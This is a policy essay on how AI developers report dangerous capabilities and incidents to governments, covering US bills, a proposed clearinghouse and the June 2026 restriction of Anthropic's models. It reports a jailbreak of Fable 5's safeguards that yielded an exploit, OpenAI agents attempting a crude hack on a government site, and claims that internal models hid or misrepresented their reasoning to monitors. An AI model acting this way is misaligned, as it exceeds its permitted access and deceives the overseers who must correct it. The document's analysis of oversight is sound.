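On August 3 an official confirmed that the administration had finalised the voluntary framework but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (2026). The White House had still not published the framework in September. Companies that attended White House briefings may know what they have agreed to report, but outsiders can't check whether they report it.

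Events that month showed that voluntary reporting can miss things because a company may not be the first to discover what its agents have done. On September 25, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had used public pages of the Securities and Exchange Commission and data from the Census Bureau in unexpected ways. It found no sign that they had reached private information. Transluce, an independent AI research lab, reported the same day that agents apparently from OpenAI had also tried a rudimentary hack on an Education Department website, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites* (2026). The attempt failed, and the department found no damage. Transluce had also alerted OpenAI to some of the activity.

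Nine days earlier, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other advocacy groups had told the Senate that companies had not been fully open about loss-of-control incidents with unreleased models. The groups argued that voluntary transparency reveals only what companies choose to disclose, and asked for mandatory independent audits.

### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump also signed an accord with AI company leaders in September. He called it "morally binding", which means it depends on the companies' goodwill.

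To oversee the next steps, he created the Super Intelligence Force, a task force chaired by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. It adopted its charter on October 15, starting a 120-day period to work out how the government should handle advanced AI, as Gold (2026) reported in *White House's AI task force gets to work*. That period ends around February 12, 2027. The task force also commissioned a report on the risks to cybersecurity and infrastructure, biosecurity, and control of AI models.

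Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, is responsible for a new system that AI companies will use to report to the government. According to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026), the system should provide early warnings of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks (tricks that get around a model's safeguards) and other issues. Most of these are incidents, but "other issues" could include a dangerous test result. A company that wanted to keep quiet could easily read the phrase more narrowly.

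The task force's leaders told companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification", but nobody discussed new laws or rules at the first meeting. Michael's role may make reporting awkward for Anthropic, because his department has labelled the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic's lawyers may hesitate to volunteer evidence that the Pentagon could use in court.

The task force has also given frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, December 4, 2026). Auditors could find capabilities that a company had missed or played down. Whether the government hears about these capabilities will depend on whom the auditors report to, and how soon.

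### The bills before Congress

Congress has not yet passed a law requiring AI developers to report dangerous capabilities or incidents. The most direct proposal is Representative Nathaniel Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act, introduced on June 25, which would require developers to report dangerous capabilities, security breaches and safety incidents. They would have seven days from discovery to tell the Secretary of Commerce, whose department would have 48 hours to pass the most serious reports to congressional leaders and committee chairs, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026). The bill's value would depend on the thresholds for reporting, which the Commerce Department would set after consulting developers.

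Three larger bills would also put the Commerce Department in charge of testing advanced AI, and would let the government block dangerous models.

The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive. The version that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July would have created an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to receive incident reports, according to Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). Developers would have had 72 hours to report, and three of the bill's four triggers required no harm, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. Under SB 53, only the deception trigger can apply before anyone is hurt. Trahan has since revised the bill so that it no longer overrides stronger state laws, but it still relies on independent organisations to examine the models.

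Senator Adam Schiff's **MONITOR Act** would require developers to get a license before releasing an advanced model. To get one, a developer would have to show the regulator or an independent verifier what its model can do. This would fill most of the gap for models intended for release, but it might do less about models that a company uses only internally.

The **SAFE AI Act**, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before both internal and external deployment. Officials could then learn of a capability at about the same time as the company, even if a manager thought it wasn't serious enough to report.

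The drawback of the SAFE AI Act is that most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months, according to Hashim and colleagues, though the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately. If the length of tasks that models can complete keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will grow 32-fold in those 18 months. Evaluators would then face very different models from the ones that prompted the bill.

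### The rules compared

| Rule | Who reports | What triggers a report | To whom, and how fast | Capabilities or incidents? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, incidents | Developers above 10^26 operations | Four kinds of critical safety incident | California emergency office, 15 days; a suitable authority within 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | Incidents |
| SB 53, summaries | The same, with revenue above $500 million | An assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use | California emergency office, normally every three months | Some capabilities |
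| RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Much the same companies | Much the same events and assessments | New York financial regulator, 72 hours or 24 hours for incidents; quarterly summaries | Incidents and some capabilities |
| EU AI Act, Article 52 | Developers of models with systemic risk | Usually, training above 10^25 operations | European Commission, two weeks | Mainly the size of the training run |
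| EU AI Act and code, incidents | The same | Serious incidents | EU AI Office, 2 to 15 days under the code | Incidents |
| EU code, model reports | Developers that follow the code | Putting a model on the EU market | EU AI Office, by release | Capabilities |
| China, 2023 measures | Providers of certain public AI services | A planned launch | Regulators, before launch | Mainly content |
| China, network-security rules | Network operators | The more serious security incidents | Regulators, four hours for most operators | Incidents |
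| US order of June 2 | Developers that volunteer | Hacking ability above a classified threshold | Federal agencies, up to 30 days before wider release | Hacking capabilities |
| Super Intelligence Force (planned) | AI companies | Breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other issues | Federal government, no published deadline | Mainly incidents |
| AI Incident Reporting Act (bill) | Developers the Commerce Department selects | Dangerous capabilities, breaches and incidents | Secretary of Commerce, seven days | Both |
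| FRONTIER Act (bill, July version) | Large developers | Four kinds of critical safety incident | Commerce Department, 72 hours | Incidents |
| MONITOR Act (bill) | Developers of advanced models | An application to release a model | Commerce Department regulator, before release | Capabilities |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators test models themselves | Planned internal or external use | Evaluators inside the company, before use | Capabilities |

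### Which jumps could a company keep to itself?

Suppose Tarn Labs is a large company that sells its models in California, New York and Europe, and that the RAISE Act is in force. The company finishes its water-utility tests on February 26 and plans to release Tarn-3 on July 31.

Neither California nor New York would require an incident report, because the tests harmed nobody and the model deceived nobody. The result would belong in a quarterly summary only if Tarn saw it as a risk from its own use of the model. Tarn would already have told the European Commission about the training run, but not about the pumps. It could wait to give both states and the AI Office its test results until July 31, the day attackers could start using the model. If it joined the federal scheme and gave the government the full 30 days, officials would get access on July 1. Even July 1 would be far too late, because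 the utilities need four months to install the fix.

The gap is therefore a dangerous capability that a company discovers in testing, before the model has done any harm and before the company releases it. Several kinds of jump fit that description:

- **Hacking under human direction.** SB 53's definition of a catastrophic risk may leave this out.
- **Help with biological weapons.** This does count as a catastrophic risk in California. But a test showing that novices could make a pathogen with an unreleased model's help is not an incident, and the federal order doesn't cover biology.
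- **Faster AI research.** A model that doubles the speed of its developer's research is not, by doing so, attacking anyone, helping with a weapon or escaping control. Yet it could bring all the other dangers forward. Anthropic's own policy has a threshold for this kind of progress, but SB 53 does not.
- **Any jump in a model that the company keeps to itself.** Rules tied to release may never apply to a prototype, even if staff use it every day or someone steals it.

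The strongest existing remedy is SB 53's requirement that large developers follow their own frameworks, but it does not oblige a company to report a sudden capability jump if the company never promised to.

Legislators had reasons to start with incidents. A death or a theft is easier to define than a dangerous ability, and incidents are rarer than worrying test results, so a small office is less likely to receive more reports than it can handle. Companies also fear that officials will leak what an unreleased model can do.

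A duty to report capabilities could also discourage companies from testing for them. If the deadline runs from the day a company discovers a capability, the company can avoid the duty by not looking. Moran's seven-day rule would therefore work best if another law required companies to run the tests. The SAFE AI Act avoids this problem because a developer can't escape a government evaluator's test by not running its own.

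## How should governments receive warnings so that they lead to action?

A legal duty to report would get Tarn's warning to an office in Washington, but somebody there would still have to read it, check it and persuade other agencies to help the water utilities. In June 2024, AI policy researchers published a plan for this part of the process after interviewing 66 experts from government, industry and universities.

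### A clearinghouse for dangerous capabilities

The plan borrows from computer security. A researcher who finds a flaw in a program usually tells its maker or a coordinating body in private, so that the maker can repair it before attackers learn about it. The 2024 plan would treat dangerous AI capabilities in a similar way:

1. A "finder" discovers the capability. This is usually the developer, but it could be a contracted evaluator, an outside researcher or a government tester.
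2. The finder sends a standard form to a clearinghouse, a single government office that receives all such reports.
3. The clearinghouse's staff decide what kind of danger the report concerns and how urgent it is (triage).
4. They pass it to a working group of agencies with a named leader, such as CISA for hacking or the health department for pathogens. If no agency fits, as with a model that might escape control, the clearinghouse keeps the case.
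5. The lead agency checks the result and organises a response with the developer and private companies. The gravest cases go to the president's National Security Council.

Some researchers want reports sorted by the decision they call for. CISA already does this with software flaws, using labels such as "track", "attend" and "act". An official knows what to do with a report marked "act" but may not with one scored 7.8 out of 10.

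They illustrated the plan with a model that, partway through training, proves able to break into critical infrastructure by itself. CISA repeats the test, the developer tightens its security, and agencies use the model to find and repair flaws. A hostile state builds a similar model a year later, but its attacks achieve little. A one-year lead now looks optimistic, since Stamos expected open-weight models to match Mythos at finding bugs within about six months.

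The clearinghouse would need about 15 staff and $8 million a year to handle 100 to 1,000 reports. With 1,000 reports, each would get about three and a half working days of one person's time, even if the staff did nothing else. That would be enough to sort reports and question the senders, but not to investigate many hard cases. Some of the experts worried that a system built around sudden jumps would miss a danger that grew in small steps, so the office would need routine results as well as alarming ones.

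### Which parts exist?

The United States now has a clearinghouse, but it is for software flaws. President Trump's order of June 2 told the Treasury to set it up with the NSA and CISA, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, and the White House launched it in July as Gold Eagle. It gathers flaw reports from government and industry, ranks them and coordinates repairs, but it does not order companies to fix anything (SC Media, *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination*, 2026). At the launch, the administration had not said which agency would run it from day to day, how it would protect sensitive data or how it would fit in with CISA's existing programmes.

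*AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) reports that experts thought the government had promised too much for Gold Eagle, but that the clearinghouse could help organisations decide what to repair first. Tarn could use Gold Eagle to report the flaw in FlowGate. But the clearinghouse has no obvious place for a report that a model can help novices make a pathogen, because there is no software to repair.

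| Part of the 2024 plan | What the United States had by December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Developers must report dangerous capabilities | Voluntary testing with CAISI, and state laws that mostly cover incidents |
| One office receives reports of every kind | Gold Eagle for software flaws, and a planned federal reporting system |
| A shared scale links severity to action | A classified threshold for hacking, and a draft industry scale for jailbreaks |
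| Each danger has a lead agency | Several agencies working on hacking, with less clarity about other dangers |

Even for hacking, it isn't clear who leads. CISA, the agency that would have to call the water utilities, takes part in Gold Eagle, but it was absent from the White House's AI task force in October (Geller, 2026, *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*).

### A weekly council

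Jen Easterly, who led CISA from 2021 to 2025, proposed a different remedy in the Oman Observer in August 2026. She called for an AI risks council where technical leaders from the main AI companies would meet senior intelligence and security officials every week. They would discuss incidents, near misses and new capabilities, including those of open-weight and Chinese models. They would then ask what the most dangerous plausible explanation was, and what the government should do now if it were true.

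After each meeting, the council would write a classified assessment setting out the most likely scenarios, the evidence for and against them, what remained unknown, and what to do. It would go to a single senior White House official, who could order more tests, convene an emergency response or take the matter to the president. Easterly argued that none of this required a new agency or law.

Easterly modelled the council on CISA's Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, in which competing technology companies shared information about threats with the government and planned defences together. It began in 2021 and helped coordinate the response that December to a serious flaw in Log4j, code used in a huge number of programs. Easterly admitted that the collaborative was imperfect. She wanted the council to have a fixed weekly schedule and an official who had to decide what happened next, both of which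 the collaborative lacked.

The best part of the proposal is that one named official must act on each assessment or explain why not. In the spring of 2026, the Treasury and the national cyber director disagreed over who should handle Mythos, and a company could not have known whose answer counted. With one person accountable, a warning is less likely to go unanswered while agencies dispute who is responsible. The arrangement still depends on that official being receptive to warnings, which Dahl considered essential and nobody can guarantee.

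A council that meets every week to look for the most dangerous plausible story will describe many dangers that never arrive, and its readers may start to skim. Asking for the least alarming plausible story too would help. Developers should keep giving test results to the government privately, so that a lagging rival doesn't learn in a meeting how far behind it is. Officials could then tell the council only what the other developers need to know. Company staff should also leave the room when officials decide whether to restrict a company's model.

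### One channel or several?

The clearinghouse and the council both bring evidence together in one place, which American agencies failed to do in 2001. But an office that receives all the evidence can also keep it from the rest of government, and a single assessor can mislead a whole government, as happened in Israel in 1973.

Suppose an office acts on 80% of sound warnings. If a developer sends each warning to two such offices, and they judge it independently, both will miss only 4% of sound warnings. But if each office also acts on 10% of unfounded warnings, at least one will act on 19% of those. The gain disappears if officials in each office assume that the other is handling the matter, or if each office receives only half the evidence.

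The most practical arrangement is probably one main office and one backup, both of which receive the whole warning. The main office would have a deadline, such as three days, to say what it will do. If it missed the deadline, the backup would take over without needing permission. Under the 2024 plan, the clearinghouse was likewise a minimum, and companies could also call an agency they already knew.

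Informal calls are quick, but they can skip the people who know how to check a claim. In June 2026 Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, personally told Treasury Secretary Bessent about a weakness in an Anthropic model, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Tech Times' *Amazon Triggered Claude Fable 5 Shutdown* (2026). The government restricted the model within days. A call like Jassy's should start an urgent technical check before the government decides what to do.

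### Direct routes for employees

All these arrangements assume that the company chooses to send a warning, but its own staff may disagree with its decision. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, November 2026), which cited more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies, reported that many employees no longer believed the most powerful internal models could be released safely. Sources said some models had hidden their reasoning or written misleading accounts of it for the people monitoring them. Some employees feared that executives would put profit first, and some insiders wanted the companies to stop training new models.

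An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that the company had delayed part of a recent model's training to improve security.

Officials can do little with the employees' account because the sources are anonymous and the article names no model, test or date. The account is at most a strategic warning. But an employee with a specific test result would face the same choice between persuading managers and calling a journalist if there were no other way to reach officials. A direct line to CAISI would let that employee show officials the result without publishing it.

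An American employee's legal protection depends on their job and what they report. SB 53 mainly protects staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer on another team who sees an alarming result may get less protection. The law also requires large developers to offer an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. Federal law protects employees of listed companies, which now include Anthropic, if they report suspected fraud against shareholders, but a frightening test result is not fraud unless the company misleads investors about it.

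Contracts can silence people too. Until May 2024, OpenAI's exit agreements put departing employees at risk of losing their shares if they criticised the company. OpenAI dropped the terms after journalists revealed them.

Employees can also be wrong. Someone who sees one test may not know that a colleague has already explained the result, and a person in a dispute with a manager may exaggerate. An employee's report should therefore be enough for officials to question the company and request a test, but not to restrict a model. The 2024 plan recommended staffing the line with specialists in AI risk, because the people who answer the government's existing hotlines might not recognise an important report.

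### Agreeing on the response in advance

Officials can save time by deciding what they will do before they know which company's model they will be doing it to. In a pre-agreed response, a defined finding triggers a defined step. Suppose Tarn, CAISI and CISA had signed the following invented agreement in January:

| Finding | Agreed step | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Tarn's tests show that a model can take over industrial control software | CAISI gets the model and repeats the test | 3 days |
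| CAISI gets a similar result | CISA alerts the software's maker and the largest users, and Tarn limits internal access | 2 days |
| The attack also works on real equipment | A named White House official decides whether to ask for a delayed release | 2 days |
| CAISI cannot reproduce the result | Tarn explains the difference, and CISA tells everyone it alerted | 7 days |

The first steps take little effort and are easy to reverse, so they can follow automatically from weak evidence. Delaying a release is much more disruptive, so the agreement sets only the deadline and leaves the decision to a person. The last row gives officials an agreed way to end an alarm, without which they will hesitate to raise one.

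The evidence that such agreements speed up action is encouraging but limited. In 2006 the psychologists Peter Gollwitzer and Paschal Sheeran combined 94 tests of "if this happens, I will do that" plans and found that the plans had a medium-to-large effect on whether people achieved their goals. The tests mostly involved individuals with personal goals, not government agencies.

A closer example comes from Bangladesh, where the United Nations had agreed to release money as soon as flood forecasts crossed a set threshold. They crossed it in July 2020, and many poor households received cash before the water peaked. The economist Ashley Pople and colleagues later found that these households were 36% less likely to go a day without eating during the flood than similar households that didn't get the cash. The households were not chosen at random, however. The study also measured only the benefit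 of early cash, so it doesn't show how much time the agreement saved.

American nuclear power plants follow similar rules. Operators must classify an emergency within 15 minutes of seeing the signs, then notify state and local authorities within another 15. In the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, the plant's operators took more than three hours to declare the most serious level. No American plant has had an accident as serious since, so nobody knows how well the rules would work in one.

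Pre-agreed responses also have weaknesses. A developer that knows the threshold can avoid the test or stop just short of the triggering result. Nobody can write a rule for a danger they haven't imagined. Some steps also need years of preparation, and an agreement to distribute masks is useless if nobody has bought any. Leicht and Phillips-Robins (2026), in *The Next Mythos Moments*, point out that companies could repair software within weeks of getting Mythos, whereas vaccines and stockpiles of protective equipment take far longer.

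### Mount Pinatubo, 1991

Volcanologists in the Philippines used a system of this kind to prevent a disaster. Mount Pinatubo had been quiet for about 500 years when steam explosions began on April 2, 1991. Hundreds of thousands of people lived around it, and Clark, a large US air base, was about 25 kilometres away. The Philippine Institute of Volcanology and Seismology asked the US Geological Survey for help, and by mid-May their joint team had given officials a five-level alert scale.

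| Level | What scientists observed | What it meant | Date raised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Slight unrest | No eruption imminent | Not used before level 2 |
| 2 | Moderate unrest, with evidence of magma | Could eventually lead to an eruption | Mid-May |
| 3 | Strong and increasing unrest | Eruption possible within two weeks | June 5 |
| 4 | Intense unrest | Eruption possible within 24 hours | June 7 |
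| 5 | Eruption under way | Eruption in progress | June 9 |

The middle levels included a time frame, which the American terror alerts never did. A mayor who needed two days to move people could see that level 4 would come too late. The scientists also kept each level in force for a set period after the volcano quieted down, because a lull can come just before an eruption.

Many people doubted the warnings. The scientists showed officials and residents a video of what eruptions had done elsewhere, including at Nevado del Ruiz in Colombia. Officials there had a map of the danger in 1985 but did not evacuate the town of Armero in time, and mudflows killed about 23,000 people in the area.

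Philippine officials widened the evacuation zone in steps, from 10 kilometres around the summit to 40. On June 10 about 15,000 Americans left Clark by road. The first large explosion came on June 12. The main eruption, one of the largest of the century, followed on June 15. A typhoon struck the same day and soaked the ash. The wet ash collapsed roofs and killed several hundred people. The US Geological Survey estimated that the forecasts and evacuations saved at least 5,000 lives.

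The main eruption came only five days after the evacuation of Clark, and the scientists had worried throughout that they would empty towns for nothing. The wording of level 4 protected them a little. It described an eruption as "possible" within 24 hours, so the warning was not false when the eruption took five days.

Setting alert levels is harder for AI than for volcanoes, because a warning can reduce a developer's sales and the same capability could appear in another country three months later. But officials could still copy the idea of defining each level by the time left. For AI, that would be the time until attackers are likely to have the capability, compared with the time defenders need.

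### The restrictions of June 2026

The US government had no such scale when it restricted Anthropic's models in June. Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on June 9. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to trusted partners for defensive work.

At 5:21 p.m. on June 12, Anthropic received a US government directive barring all foreign nationals from using either model, including those in the United States and the company's own foreign employees. The letter gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationalities immediately, so it shut off both models for everyone.

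The directive followed the report from Amazon, whose researchers had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic described the method as little more than asking the model to read some code and fix its mistakes. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that weaker models, including one from OpenAI and one from China, could find the same flaws, and that every model the company tried, even its small Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit.

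On June 24 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the government had also asked the company to release its next model, GPT-5.6, to a short list of trusted partners first. Officials would approve each customer's access. Stan (2026) reports in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* that the request grew out of talks with the national cyber director's office and the White House science office. Leicht and Phillips-Robins describe the request more strongly, as a bar on public release.

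The government let more than 100 American companies and agencies use Mythos 5 again on June 26, and lifted the remaining controls on June 30. By then Anthropic had trained a filter that blocked Amazon's method more than 99% of the time, though it also refused harmless requests more often. In return for the removal of the controls, Anthropic agreed to look for and report security risks, work with officials on releases, and disclose malicious use of the models. Cyber Security News (2026) reported that the Commerce Department kept the right to restore the restrictions.

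### Were they proportionate?

The government had some reason to act quickly. Fable 5 was publicly available and had the same abilities as Mythos 5 behind its safeguards. If the method had unlocked all of those abilities, attackers could have used them at once, and an 18-day pause would have been a minor harm by comparison. Officials could not have known on the first afternoon how many the method had unlocked.

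The government could easily have learned that Amazon's finding added little by running the same requests through older models. Anthropic made that comparison the same day for at least one rival model. The government could also have asked for a fix first, or restricted only the tasks in the report. Restricting Mythos 5 is especially hard to justify on the basis of Amazon's finding. Its users were trusted defenders who didn't need to get past Fable's safeguards, and they lost a tool for repairing their own systems.

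On the public evidence, the June 12 directive was disproportionate. But that evidence comes mostly from Anthropic, which was losing money every day, and officials may have had other information. Anthropic is also the only public source for the claim that CAISI's researchers judged the safeguards extraordinarily strong. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) cites a Politico report that Amodei had resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily, so the directive may not have been the government's first step.

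The request to OpenAI was easier to defend. It came before the launch, so nobody lost a service they already relied on, and trusted users could still get the model. Its weakness was that officials approved customers one by one without publishing criteria, so a hospital they turned down would not have known what to change.

Working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google, Anthropic has since proposed a scale for rating jailbreaks. It would score how much a jailbreak adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack, and how easily others can find it. Amazon's method would score low on what it adds, since weaker models could do the same. It might score higher on how easily others can find it, since it began with an ordinary request. The companies have not yet explained how to combine the scores, so two officials could still reach opposite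 conclusions about the same jailbreak. CAISI should help write the scale, because the companies would otherwise be grading their own products.

### Do penalties discourage candour?

People who give warnings are often punished for it. In 1973 an Israeli officer was reprimanded for predicting a Syrian attack. In January 1986 engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the space shuttle's booster rockets, warned that cold weather could stop the rubber seals from working. Managers overruled them, and the shuttle *Challenger* broke apart the next day, killing seven people. Allan McDonald, who had refused to approve the launch and then told investigators about the warning, lost his position. He got it back after members of Congress threatened the company's contracts.

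Companies face a similar calculation. Suppose Tarn thinks a warning has a 10% chance of provoking a shutdown that would cost it $300 million, an expected cost of $30 million. If Tarn's safety framework promised such a warning and it stayed silent, California could fine it at most $1 million per violation. Tarn might still warn the government to avoid lawsuits and disgrace after a disaster, but those consequences are distant and uncertain. Leicht and Phillips-Robins fear that a developer that finds biological dangers in its next model might "think twice about approaching the administration".

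The June episode is only indirect evidence for that fear, because Anthropic lost the sales over a report that Amazon made. Other companies may learn to keep quiet about their own models and report their competitors' models. Amazon had invested heavily in Anthropic and hosted its models, so rivalry is a poor explanation for its report, but the next company to call the Treasury might have more to gain. Anthropic had also admitted at launch that no model could resist every jailbreak, but this didn't protect it.

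But the controls also led to promises of more reporting. Anthropic offered officials early access to models that significantly advance national-security capabilities, and to the safeguards around them. Threats can therefore increase the reporting a government demands while reducing what companies volunteer. Nobody can measure that reduction, because warnings that companies decide not to send leave no public trace.

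In October the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, confirmed that it had sent subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI. CBS News reported that it wanted documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy, and it later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. An investigation into whether companies misled their customers is legitimate, and a company that described its products honestly has less to fear from it. But it could also make warnings harder to check, because a lawyer who expects the FTC to read every internal safety memo may advise staff to write fewer of them, or to phone CAISI instead of sending records.

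Legal protection could reduce this problem. American aviation has used it since 1976. Pilots can report mistakes confidentially to NASA, which has no power to punish them. If a pilot breaks a rule unintentionally and reports it within ten days, the aviation regulator normally waives the penalty. The scheme excludes accidents and crimes, but it lets regulators learn about near misses they would otherwise never hear of.

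There are good arguments against extending this protection to AI companies. A pilot gains little from reporting a mistake, but a company with a dangerous product could file a report mainly to obtain immunity. People harmed by the product might then lose their claim to compensation. The protection might also stop officials from restricting a dangerous model.

A narrow rule would avoid most of these problems. Regulators could not use a company's warning as evidence against it or release the warning to competitors, provided the warning was prompt and honest. They could still punish the underlying conduct if they proved it from other evidence, and victims could still sue. The rule would not limit emergency restrictions, but the government would have to give its reasons and have CAISI check the evidence within a few days. Companies would still run some risk by warning, but less than they did in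 June.

### Warning allied governments

A flaw in FlowGate endangers every country whose utilities use it, but a developer in California may think to warn only the US government. The 2024 plan suggested that the US government could pass warnings to the Five Eyes, its intelligence alliance with Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, or to other countries one at a time. It left the details of sharing across borders to later work.

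Passing every warning through Washington lets officials protect sources and coordinate the timing. But an ally then hears nothing if one American office is slow, or if the two governments are quarrelling about something else. An ally that receives only a summary also cannot check it. Britain believed the American warnings that Russia would invade Ukraine sooner than France and Germany did, partly because it saw more of the evidence.

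Britain has an advantage with AI too. UK AISI helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch, so it had its own view of the model. Most governments have no comparable institute with early access. The June controls then showed how quickly access can disappear. They applied to all foreign nationals and, by Anthropic's account, made no exception for allies. When Washington began to restore access to Mythos 5, it started with American organisations. On June 30 Anthropic was still negotiating access for its international partners.

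After checking that export rules allow it, Tarn could send its one-page warning to UK AISI and the cyber-defence agencies of other affected allies on the same day it warns CAISI. It should tell each recipient who else has the page, and send the technical annexes only to those who will repeat the test or install the fix. More readers mean a greater risk of a leak, so a country where nobody uses FlowGate doesn't need the warning yet.

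The deadline for telling allies is the day the fix comes out, because attackers can then study the fix to work out the flaw. If American utilities have been preparing since March 1 and Canadian ones first hear about FlowGate on March 19, the Canadians will begin four months of repairs just as attackers begin looking for the flaw.
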